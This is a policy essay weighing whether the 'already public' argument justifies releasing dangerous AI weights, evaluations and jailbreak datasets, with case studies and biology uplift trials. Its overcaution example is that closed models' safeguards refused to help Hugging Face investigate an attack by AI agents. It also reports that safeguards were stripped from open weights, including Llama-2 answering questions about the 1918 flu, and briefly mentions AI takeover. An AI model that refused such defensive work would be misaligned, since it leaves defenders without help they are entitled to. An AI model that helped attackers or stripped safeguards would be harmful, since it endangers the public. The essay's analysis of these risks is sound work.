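# When Does Prior Public Availability Justify Releasing Dangerous AI Artifacts and Weights?

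## The argument and the things it is applied to

Developers and researchers often defend publishing something dangerous with the "already public" argument, the claim that releasing it adds little harm because it, or an equivalent, is already obtainable. Security researchers have long made this argument about exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to attack. AI developers now make it about model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. It applies equally to the tests and prompt collections that researchers use to study dangerous models. Judging the argument means comparing the world with the release to the world without it, which is the baseline. The marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it.

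### The Mythos dispute of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had already found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic did not release it for general sale. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave access for defensive work to launch partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted defenders to adapt before then.

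A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public with heavy safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

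Two weeks into the shutdown, the columnist Tom Uren dismissed the debate in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), published on the policy site Lawfare. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Uren argued that open-weight models had come close enough to closed ones to be very useful to attackers, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should focus on securing computer systems.

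Uren's evidence is weaker than his headline suggests. He cites an independent evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 did well on structured security tasks but less well at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back. He also describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with vague prompts and poor precautions. But the man used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models, which between them flagged ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can fail, but Uren reports no test of his judgement that an open-weight model would have served the man equally well.

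Anthropic had already made a version of the same argument in its own defense. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the capability behind the order was "widely available from other models". It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration at issue. This claim is much narrower than Uren's because it concerns the flaws in one report, not everything Mythos can do. Anthropic's case also differs, as The Next Web pointed out in *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controls, whereas anyone can copy and alter published weights forever.

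The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic has kept its two-tier arrangement. *Claude Mythos 5.2* goes to vetted organisations, and the public gets a Fable version of the same model with safeguards.

### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. An equivalent of the item is public.
2. The people who would misuse the item can get that equivalent and make it work.
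3. So releasing the item adds little harm.
4. So releasing it is justified.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as "equivalent". Soon after the Mythos announcement, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* described tests in which the security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the piece of code containing one of Mythos's showcase flaws. All eight models found the flaw. When given the corrected code, most of them still reported a flaw, and only one was right every time. Fort acknowledges that AISLE had isolated the relevant code beforehand and had not shown open models doing the whole job alone. *Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street Institute, nonetheless cites AISLE's work as a sign that Anthropic contained one model while the capability spread elsewhere. The evidence for this premise comes from side-by-side tests of new and existing models, and the choice of task matters a great deal.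 A model can match another at spotting a flaw in a short extract but be far worse at finding that extract in a large program.

Premise 2 is about people. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that far fewer actors can afford to run a model of Mythos's size than can download one. This weakens the case for alarm over open weights, but it also means that many misusers may be unable to run a public equivalent. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) places the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are able enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Relevant evidence comes from biology trials, which compare public information with what people can actually do, and from software security records of how many attackers take up exploit code after its publication.

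Step 3 can fail even if both premises are granted. A release may make a thing easier to find or use, and attackers may act on it faster than defenders can make repairs. Each release also becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer measures (baseline drift), so a long series of negligible additions can add up to a large one.

Step 4 requires a judgement about benefits and about who may impose risks on whom, and companies and legislators have made that judgement differently in their policies and laws. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adopted marginal risk as its framework in a 2024 review of open weights, but added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. Uren's argument stops before step 4. He concludes that restriction will fail, which is advice to governments and does not settle whether a developer should publish.

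### Three things "already public" can mean

In the simplest case, the exact item is already public. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared, as Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Uploading another copy after that mainly makes the weights easier to get. That can still matter, because a copy on a popular site may reach people who would never have found the original. The software platform GitHub told NTIA that even publicly posted content is obscure by default, and that its spread depends on platforms and sharing.

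In a weaker version of the argument, the same information is public in another form. GitHub also asked NTIA to compare models with the dangerous information that books and search engines already provide. This version depends almost entirely on premise 2, because a model or a worked example may supply labour and skill that readers of books would have to supply themselves.

Uren makes the third version of the argument, that a rival's equivalent is public or soon will be. Shevlane and Dafoe say developers should ignore this consideration. If every group can justify publishing by saying that another group probably will, every group publishes, so they want researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. One objection is that a lone developer does not decide for the field, and that its restraint may disadvantage its own users without stopping anyone. This objection is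 strong when the rival has already released its equivalent, but much weaker when the release is only expected, because defenders can use the time before it. Anthropic cited its forecast of 6 to 12 months as a reason for defenders to move quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise treats the lag it measured, four to seven months, as time to prepare.

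### Weights, evaluations and jailbreak datasets

Information about a software flaw is useful only to people who understand it. Once published, it can't be withdrawn, but the software's maker can usually fix the flaw, which makes the information useless. AI artifacts each differ from this kind of information in at least one of these ways.

Weights are a working tool that many people can use. NTIA notes that customising a trained model takes far less knowledge and computing power than training one, though the largest models need expensive hardware. The developer cannot take the weights back once they are released. The French company Mistral AI, for example, published its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to have no central point of control. Releasing a corrected version may not help either, because anyone can keep running the old one. AISI found that people who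 hold the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that the hosting site Hugging Face has thousands of versions of advanced models whose safeguards users have deliberately removed.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm. In one of AISI's, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Publishing" such a test can mean publishing a score, a method, or the tasks with their solutions, and these carry different risks. A score is close to an ordinary fact, though it can help someone choose which model to misuse. Tasks with solutions may teach people the dangerous skill or be used to train another model. An evaluator who regrets publishing them can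 write new tasks, which restores the test's value but does not remove copies of the old ones.

Jailbreak datasets, collections of prompts that have made models give answers they were trained to refuse, require the least skill to use, since a user may only have to paste in some text. A fix is possible if the target is a closed model. After the June dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. No one can add such a fix to weights that are already on someone else's computer. Public availability can also lower or raise a jailbreak's severity on Anthropic's draft rating scale. The severity falls if other tools already achieve the same result and rises if the technique itself is easy to find online.

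### The life of a software flaw

Much of the measured evidence on publication comes from software security. The process starts when a researcher, a criminal or an AI model finds a flaw, a mistake that lets an outsider do something the software's maker never intended. Until the maker learns of it, the flaw is called a zero-day, and nobody can be expected to have a fix.

The next step is disclosure. A researcher usually tells the maker first and the public later, often after about a month. The maker uses the time to write a patch, a corrected piece of code. Releasing the patch protects those who install it, but anyone who compares the old code with the new can then see where the mistake was. Other researchers may publish a proof of concept, code that only shows the flaw can be triggered, and somebody may write a full exploit, before or after the patch exists.

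The last stage is installing the fix, which users and companies do at very different speeds. A flaw that is public but not yet fixed on every device is an N-day, and the patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation. Fixes can also be delayed at earlier stages. By late May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6%, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. An exploit for a public flaw may therefore be nearly useless or devastating, depending on how many machines still lack the fix.

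### From full disclosure to GPT-2

Security researchers have argued for decades over how much to publish about the flaws they find. Those who favour full disclosure hold that attackers will find the flaws regardless, that defenders need the details, and that secrecy protects nobody for long. Their opponents answer that publication helps attackers who would not have found the flaws on their own. Most of the field settled on a compromise in which researchers tell the maker before they publish.

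Shevlane and Dafoe explain why openness tends to work in software security. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. There are also so many flaws that attackers would probably find many of them on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with viruses that have no vaccine and with a weakness in master-key locks, published by a researcher in 2003, that could be fully fixed only by replacing the lock system.

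OpenAI brought the dispute into AI in February 2019 with *Better language models and their implications*, which announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam, and released a much smaller version. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from software security. OpenAI admitted from the start that others could reproduce the work, and claimed only that withholding the model would limit who could do so first and give people time to discuss the implications. In May it released a medium version, partly because many actors could already train something similar.

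By August, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues justified the release partly on the ground that their replication was "not unique". Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because every replicator can point to the others. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the copies had made OpenAI's restraint moot, the same word Uren used about Mythos seven years later.

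OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, having found no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a survey by researchers at Cornell University, in which people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August model. OpenAI called the increase low. This is an early case of baseline drift, because OpenAI's own August release had raised the baseline. Against the May model, which scored 6.07, the increase would have been 0.84 instead of 0.19. There was also nothing like a software patch to prevent misuse. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too little to rely on alone.

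### What openness is good for

The case for open weights rests on their benefits as well as their harmlessness. Its fullest recent statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed on 24 July. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined within days, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices, that competition spreads the gains, and that customers keep control of their data. They concede that developers cannot control or easily trace weights after release, but reply that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that many independent reviewers will find more problems than a few companies can.

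AISI accepts much of this, though it warns of the irreversible risk. It adds that no provider can change or withdraw an open-weight model that a user depends on, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also presents ownership as the main attraction, contrasting it with a future in which people use AI only on a company's terms.

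The best concrete example concerns defence. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it meant submitting real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, and sent no sensitive data outside.

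Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July. He agreed with its points about access, competition and control, and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building a defence would take years. He wanted to settle such questions case by case, through mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release.

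The "already public" argument also applies to these benefits. If an equivalent is already available, honest users can get it too, so one more release adds less for them. Combining the benefits with the argument works best where misusers already have what they need and honest users do not, as at Hugging Face, where the safeguards on closed models blocked the people investigating the attack.

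## How to calculate what a release adds

To check a developer's claim that a release "adds little", other people need to know what the developer is comparing the release with, who would misuse it and what obstacles they would face. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for supplying this information about open-weight models.

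### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that someone is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a government agency need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical (spam filters) or legal (laws against distributing abuse images).
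4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Does the open model add anything to the harm in step 2, or get past any of the defences in step 3?
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with help from the model itself.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse they had identified, and found six incomplete. Four offered no evidence on step 4. Hazell, who studied spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient), explained how unskilled criminals could have a language model write the emails, but did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in mail services and operating systems. Seger and colleagues, writing about malware, named no particular attackers and did not compare open models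 with web searches or jailbroken closed models.

The biology study had the same gap. Kaufman (2023), in *Public Weights?*, describes how coworkers at the biosecurity group SecureBio cheaply removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama-2-70B, which would then answer questions about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such information is on the internet anyway. That doesn't show the risk is small, and they say only that the six studies do not, on their own, establish an increase in risk. A developer who cites Kapoor and colleagues as proof of safety is assuming that an unmeasured increase is zero.

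Nearly three years later, most of those measurements are still missing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models. It accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, but reports that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

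Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had long had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because one person could adapt an open model to a particular victim and share the result, and people with no skill could then use it on an ordinary laptop. People had already been making such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. This case is a good counterexample to the "already public" argument, because the marginal risk was high even though people could already make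 the images.

The low rating for software flaws dates from early 2024 and rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results on AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed none of its 15 attempts, while Mythos Preview completed six of ten about five months later. Both models are closed, but by AISI's measure, open models follow closed ones within months. The balance may still favour defenders, who have the new models too, but that would need new evidence.

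In Step 4, the analyst can also choose the baseline, comparing an open release either with the world as it is or with offering the same model only through a service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service would be safe, because its safeguards can fail too. An open release adds less risk compared with the service if those safeguards fail often.

The steps don't determine whether a release is justified. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps provide no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the marginal risk, and don't help with kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

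### A formula and a worked example

Multiplying four quantities gives the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = potential misusers × share who try × chance of success × loss per success

An analyst calculates this with and without the release, and the difference is the marginal risk. Anterola and colleagues use nearly the same formula, but they merge the first two quantities into a number of attempts and add up the results over different kinds of attack. Keeping the two quantities separate is useful here because easier access can change how many people try, even if they learn nothing from it.

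A hypothetical attack tool is already public but awkward to install. Of 1,000 people who might misuse it, 2% try in a given year, 10% of those succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. If somebody then releases the same tool with an installer and clear instructions, and 6% try and 15% of those succeed, the expected loss rises to $9 million. The marginal risk of the release is the difference, $7 million a year, even though it contained no new information about the attack.

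| What the new package changes | Share who try | Chance of success | Expected successes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no release) | 2% | 10% | 2 | $2 million |
| Only the chance of success | 2% | 15% | 3 | $3 million |
| Only the share who try | 6% | 10% | 6 | $6 million |
| Both | 6% | 15% | 9 | $9 million |

If researchers give people a tool and count how many succeed, they can measure only the chance of success. Here they would find a rise from 10% to 15%, which suggests an extra $1 million, when the full increase is $7 million. Evidence on the share of people who try has to come from other sources, such as software security records.

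Someone other than the original developer can do the packaging. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use a model into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools up to organisations with resources like a developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An assessment of what ordinary users could do with the original weights will therefore underestimate both the share who try and their chance of success.

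When an attack has several stages that must all work, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. Suppose the 10% in the example came from three stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%. Instructions that raised the middle chance to 60% would raise the overall chance to the 15% in the example. Perfect instructions for that stage would raise it only to 25%, because each of the other two stages would still fail half the time. Anterola and colleagues apply this to biological weapons, where a model may help a great deal with planning while the physical work stays hard. They add that attackers can often choose between several routes through a stage, so an analyst who treats the stage as a single obstacle will underestimate their chance of success.

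Using their formula for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimated that offering a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public service would add $67.9 billion of expected harm a year. They present this figure as an illustration, and it is little more than that, because most of the inputs are their own guesses. They scaled the formula to a worldwide cybercrime cost of about $500 billion, which could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI cancelled half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, to about $18 billion. For open weights, they would multiply the harm by a further factor, possibly above 1, but they have no measurements for that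 factor either.

A bigger obstacle to using the $67.9 billion in a dispute about prior availability is the baseline. Anterola and colleagues compare a world with the model to a world without AI, whereas the "already public" argument is about a world that already has other models. The developer of a second model like Mythos would have to subtract the harm that the first already makes possible, and might be left with very little added harm. That subtraction is legitimate for one release, but repeating it many times leads to baseline drift, a danger that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes.

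### When an equivalent is coming anyway

Often no equivalent is public yet, but people expect one soon. If the packaged tool in the example would appear in five months anyway, releasing it now causes five months of extra harm, or about $2.9 million at $7 million a year.

This discount depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose the developer thinks rivals are equally likely to take five months or two years to release the equivalent. The expected extra harm is then about $8.5 million, almost three times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the two-year case. Shevlane and Dafoe would not allow the discount at all, since every developer could claim it by pointing to the others.

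Defenders also lose five months in which they could have prepared before attackers had the tool. Suppose that preparation would have cut the extra harm over the following seven months from a yearly rate of $7 million to $4 million, and that defenders can't achieve the same cut while under attack. The early release then adds a further $1.75 million in harm, for a total of about $4.7 million in the first year. If defenders wouldn't have used the five months to prepare, the further harm is zero.

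In a post for Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the best open models about six months behind the closed ones. That leaves time for warnings and planning, but he doubts governments would do much with it, because he thinks they are far more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them. He would therefore put political effort into prevention only where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of an AI takeover, but not of hacking and mostly not of bioterrorism. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects governments to act after the first few deaths. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might never be a small attack to serve as a warning.

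His argument is more convincing about future models than about those already released, because a ban passed after the first disaster can stop the next release but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A developer who waits gives up some months of benefit but can still release later, and keeping that option matters most when the inputs to the formula are as uncertain as they are here.

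### Why small-scale availability does not license large-scale availability

Filan (2023), in *If a little is good, is more better?*, argues that defending a release by pointing to something similar that society already tolerates works only if costs and benefits both grow in proportion to the number of people involved. People sometimes use this defense for a model that teaches virology, arguing that if the model is unacceptable, virology textbooks and teachers must be too, which they consider absurd.

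In the comments Filan gives an example. Each use of some technology has a 99% chance of bringing a gain of 2 and a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 100. A single use is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100, or 0.98, so it is worth having. Now suppose that a disaster also wipes out all the gains, as a pandemic that killed everyone would. The expected value of *n* uses is

2*n* × 0.99ⁿ − 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

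The expected value peaks at about 21 at fifty uses, then falls, turning negative at 125. At a thousand uses, it is about −100, and the chance of escaping disaster is about 1 in 23,000. So someone could consistently want many more people to study virology and still oppose giving everyone on Earth an expert tutor.

In Filan's example, one use has a positive expected value but many uses have a negative one, because a single disaster cancels all the gains. One commenter objected that if many draws from an urn have a negative expected value, a single draw must have one too. That is correct when gains and losses simply add up, in which case a thousand uses would be worth 980. Filan's reasoning therefore fits pandemics much better than ransomware, where one company's loss does not erase another's gains. Crimes like ransomware can still do damage at scale by exhausting the defences against them.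 Kapoor and colleagues worry, for instance, that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police who investigate them.

Other commenters doubted that textbooks and models are alike even at the same scale. One suggested that learning virology the slow way selects for talent and dedication, and puts the student among colleagues who pass on ethical norms and might notice someone dangerous. Someone using a model can learn alone. Filan answered that this might be true, but he was not optimistic about the morals of elites and didn't want to rely on it. Another participant mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited from top universities.

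A different commenter took the appeal to textbooks as a claim about fairness, in which a model that only makes public information more accessible does nothing newly wrong and so should not be penalised. Calculating expected values will not persuade someone who holds that view, but it matters to anyone who accepts that accessibility can itself cause harm. Even then, the result does not always count against release. Filan notes that some activities may be bad when a few people do them and good when many do, and that benefits may grow faster than the number of users.

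### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publication can reduce harm as well as add to it, because defenders can also use what is published. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how likely attackers and defenders each were to get the knowledge anyway, and how well each could apply it. For defenders, they also ask how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it could be spread. Warning people helps little if the danger is already obvious. Their extreme example of knowledge that favors attackers is nuclear engineering in the 1960s, when a centrifuge design would have helped a country build a bomb but not a better shelter.

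They expected publication to favour attackers more often in AI than in software security, mainly because AI can stand in for people, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits rather than faulty code. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. That habit is useful, and no software update can remove it. Warning the public can also do harm if people start to distrust true information.

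Attackers can train their systems to evade detectors, which weakens the common argument that defenders can detect AI-made material, sometimes with the model that produced it. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator Grover, reports that when Grover's articles were filtered through a detector, those that got through were harder to catch unless the detector had many of them to learn from. Even a good detector may be impractical. Screening phone calls for synthetic voices could require surveillance of private conversations, and would sometimes flag real people.

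Shevlane and Dafoe also suspected that the likely defenders need publication least. Large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, who would probably reach the insight by themselves. Some governments that run disinformation campaigns might too, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a release by its most capable misusers when many others have little talent or computing power. Different parts of a release help different people. A scientific insight is most useful to able groups that had narrowly missed it, code is most useful to less able groups, and weights are most useful to those who cannot afford to train a model.

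They called their conclusion tentative and confined it to security, leaving out the economic and scientific benefits of openness. Part of it needs revising now that models find flaws in software, because defenders can use the models to find flaws and makers can patch them. Releasing a model still differs from ordinary disclosure of a flaw, because anyone with the model can keep looking for new flaws after one is patched. Patching may also be slow, as it was for the open-source flaws that Anthropic disclosed.

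### Setting harm against the other benefits

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, attempts the whole calculation for models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He compares open release with a world in which no such model is open and the closed ones have good safeguards. He thinks open release would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

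Greenblatt puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million. Multiplying those figures gives only about 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching his estimate requires an added chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He does expect a few extreme events to cause much of the harm, and he stresses how uncertain the number is. A commenter used the average since 1900 to estimate that epidemics would kill about 2.4 million people a year anyway, which makes Greenblatt's figure an increase of roughly 4%.

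Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which gives a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are that large, but still thinks such a release would probably do more good than harm. Open weights help researchers outside the companies study AI safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects both effects to lower the risk that AI systems take over, which he puts at roughly 30%. He doesn't estimate by how much, although his conclusion depends on it. He calls release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and declines to campaign for it.

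The benefit of a release, like the harm, must be measured against a baseline. Greenblatt says the benefit would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. He also wants developers who release such weights to filter virology out of the training data first, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. By his estimate, that reduction would save at least 50,000 lives a year.

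## Public information compared with working ability: the biology trials

Researchers can test developers' claim that dangerous biological information is already on the internet. One group of people gets the internet, another gets the internet plus an AI model, and both attempt the same task. Any advantage the second group has is the model's uplift, the ability it adds to what people already had. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) justifies using the internet as the control on the grounds that it is the alternative people can reach most easily. If the group with the model does better, having the information online was not enough. Equal results mean either that the internet already supplied what people needed or that neither the internet nor the model did.

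A model might help in four ways. It can find facts, though a search engine often does this nearly as well. It can assemble facts scattered across many papers into a plan. It can correct errors, such as a step that would not work. It might also help with the practical work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge means skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye when a reaction is finished, and tricks that laboratory workers pass on without writing them down. Most of it is not on the internet, though the facts often are.

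### Written plans

The early trials found little evidence that chatbots helped. The think tank RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). The two groups' plans were about equally viable. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed in 64% of such trials. The chatbots dated from summer 2023 and had their ordinary safeguards, so some teams lost time to refusals.

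OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Access to the model raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students, which OpenAI called at most a mild uplift and too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either trial as definitive, because both had serious limitations.

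Newer models helped participants more. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who had the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Neither model had safeguards. Each average had a margin of 11 to 13 points either way. Every participant made critical mistakes.

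The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as much as the control group. In its analysis, Anthropic treated anything up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk and 5 times as a significant additional risk. This trial could not have reached 5, because a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's 25%. Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to the limit to rule out danger, and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls that decision largely justified, but finds no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

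The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial in which non-experts wrote protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. The group with a model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gives this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 34% in the model group, or 3.4 times the rate. If half the internet group had succeeded, the model group's rate would be 82%, only 1.6 times as high.

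Trained biologists also benefit from using AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons, to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet, though nobody wrote a complete one. Every participant could look up the published work, so the model probably helped people assemble and correct the information.

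The largest of these trials had more mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested an unreleased model on 527 people with little relevant training, spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In biology, 49 people planned with the model from the start and 90 planned with only a search engine. Half of those 90 later revised their plans with the model.

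Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria, and Amazon retrained the model before release until they no longer did. In biology, experts rated 19% of the model-assisted work as equal to an expert's instruction, but the plans showed no material improvement. Nobody revised a plan with only the internet, so some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from the extra day. This would exaggerate the model's effect, so it can't explain why biology showed no material improvement. The strict criteria might explain it, since a clear improvement in new plans alone would not have counted.

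### Work in the laboratory

A good plan is only useful to someone who can carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude helps people carry out basic laboratory tasks, and found no uplift in a trial with eight people. But the people with only the internet did surprisingly well too, which Anthropic thought suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many suppose. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone. It was also too small to give a statistically significant answer.

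*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions and nobody to ask. The people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

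Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the model group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The model group also got further in general, with more completions on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

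Chat records show that the models gave usable instructions for routine work, but often gave wrong answers on a task that required precise analysis of genetic sequences. People with models ordered their materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique instead of just describing it. Over the weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that models helped.

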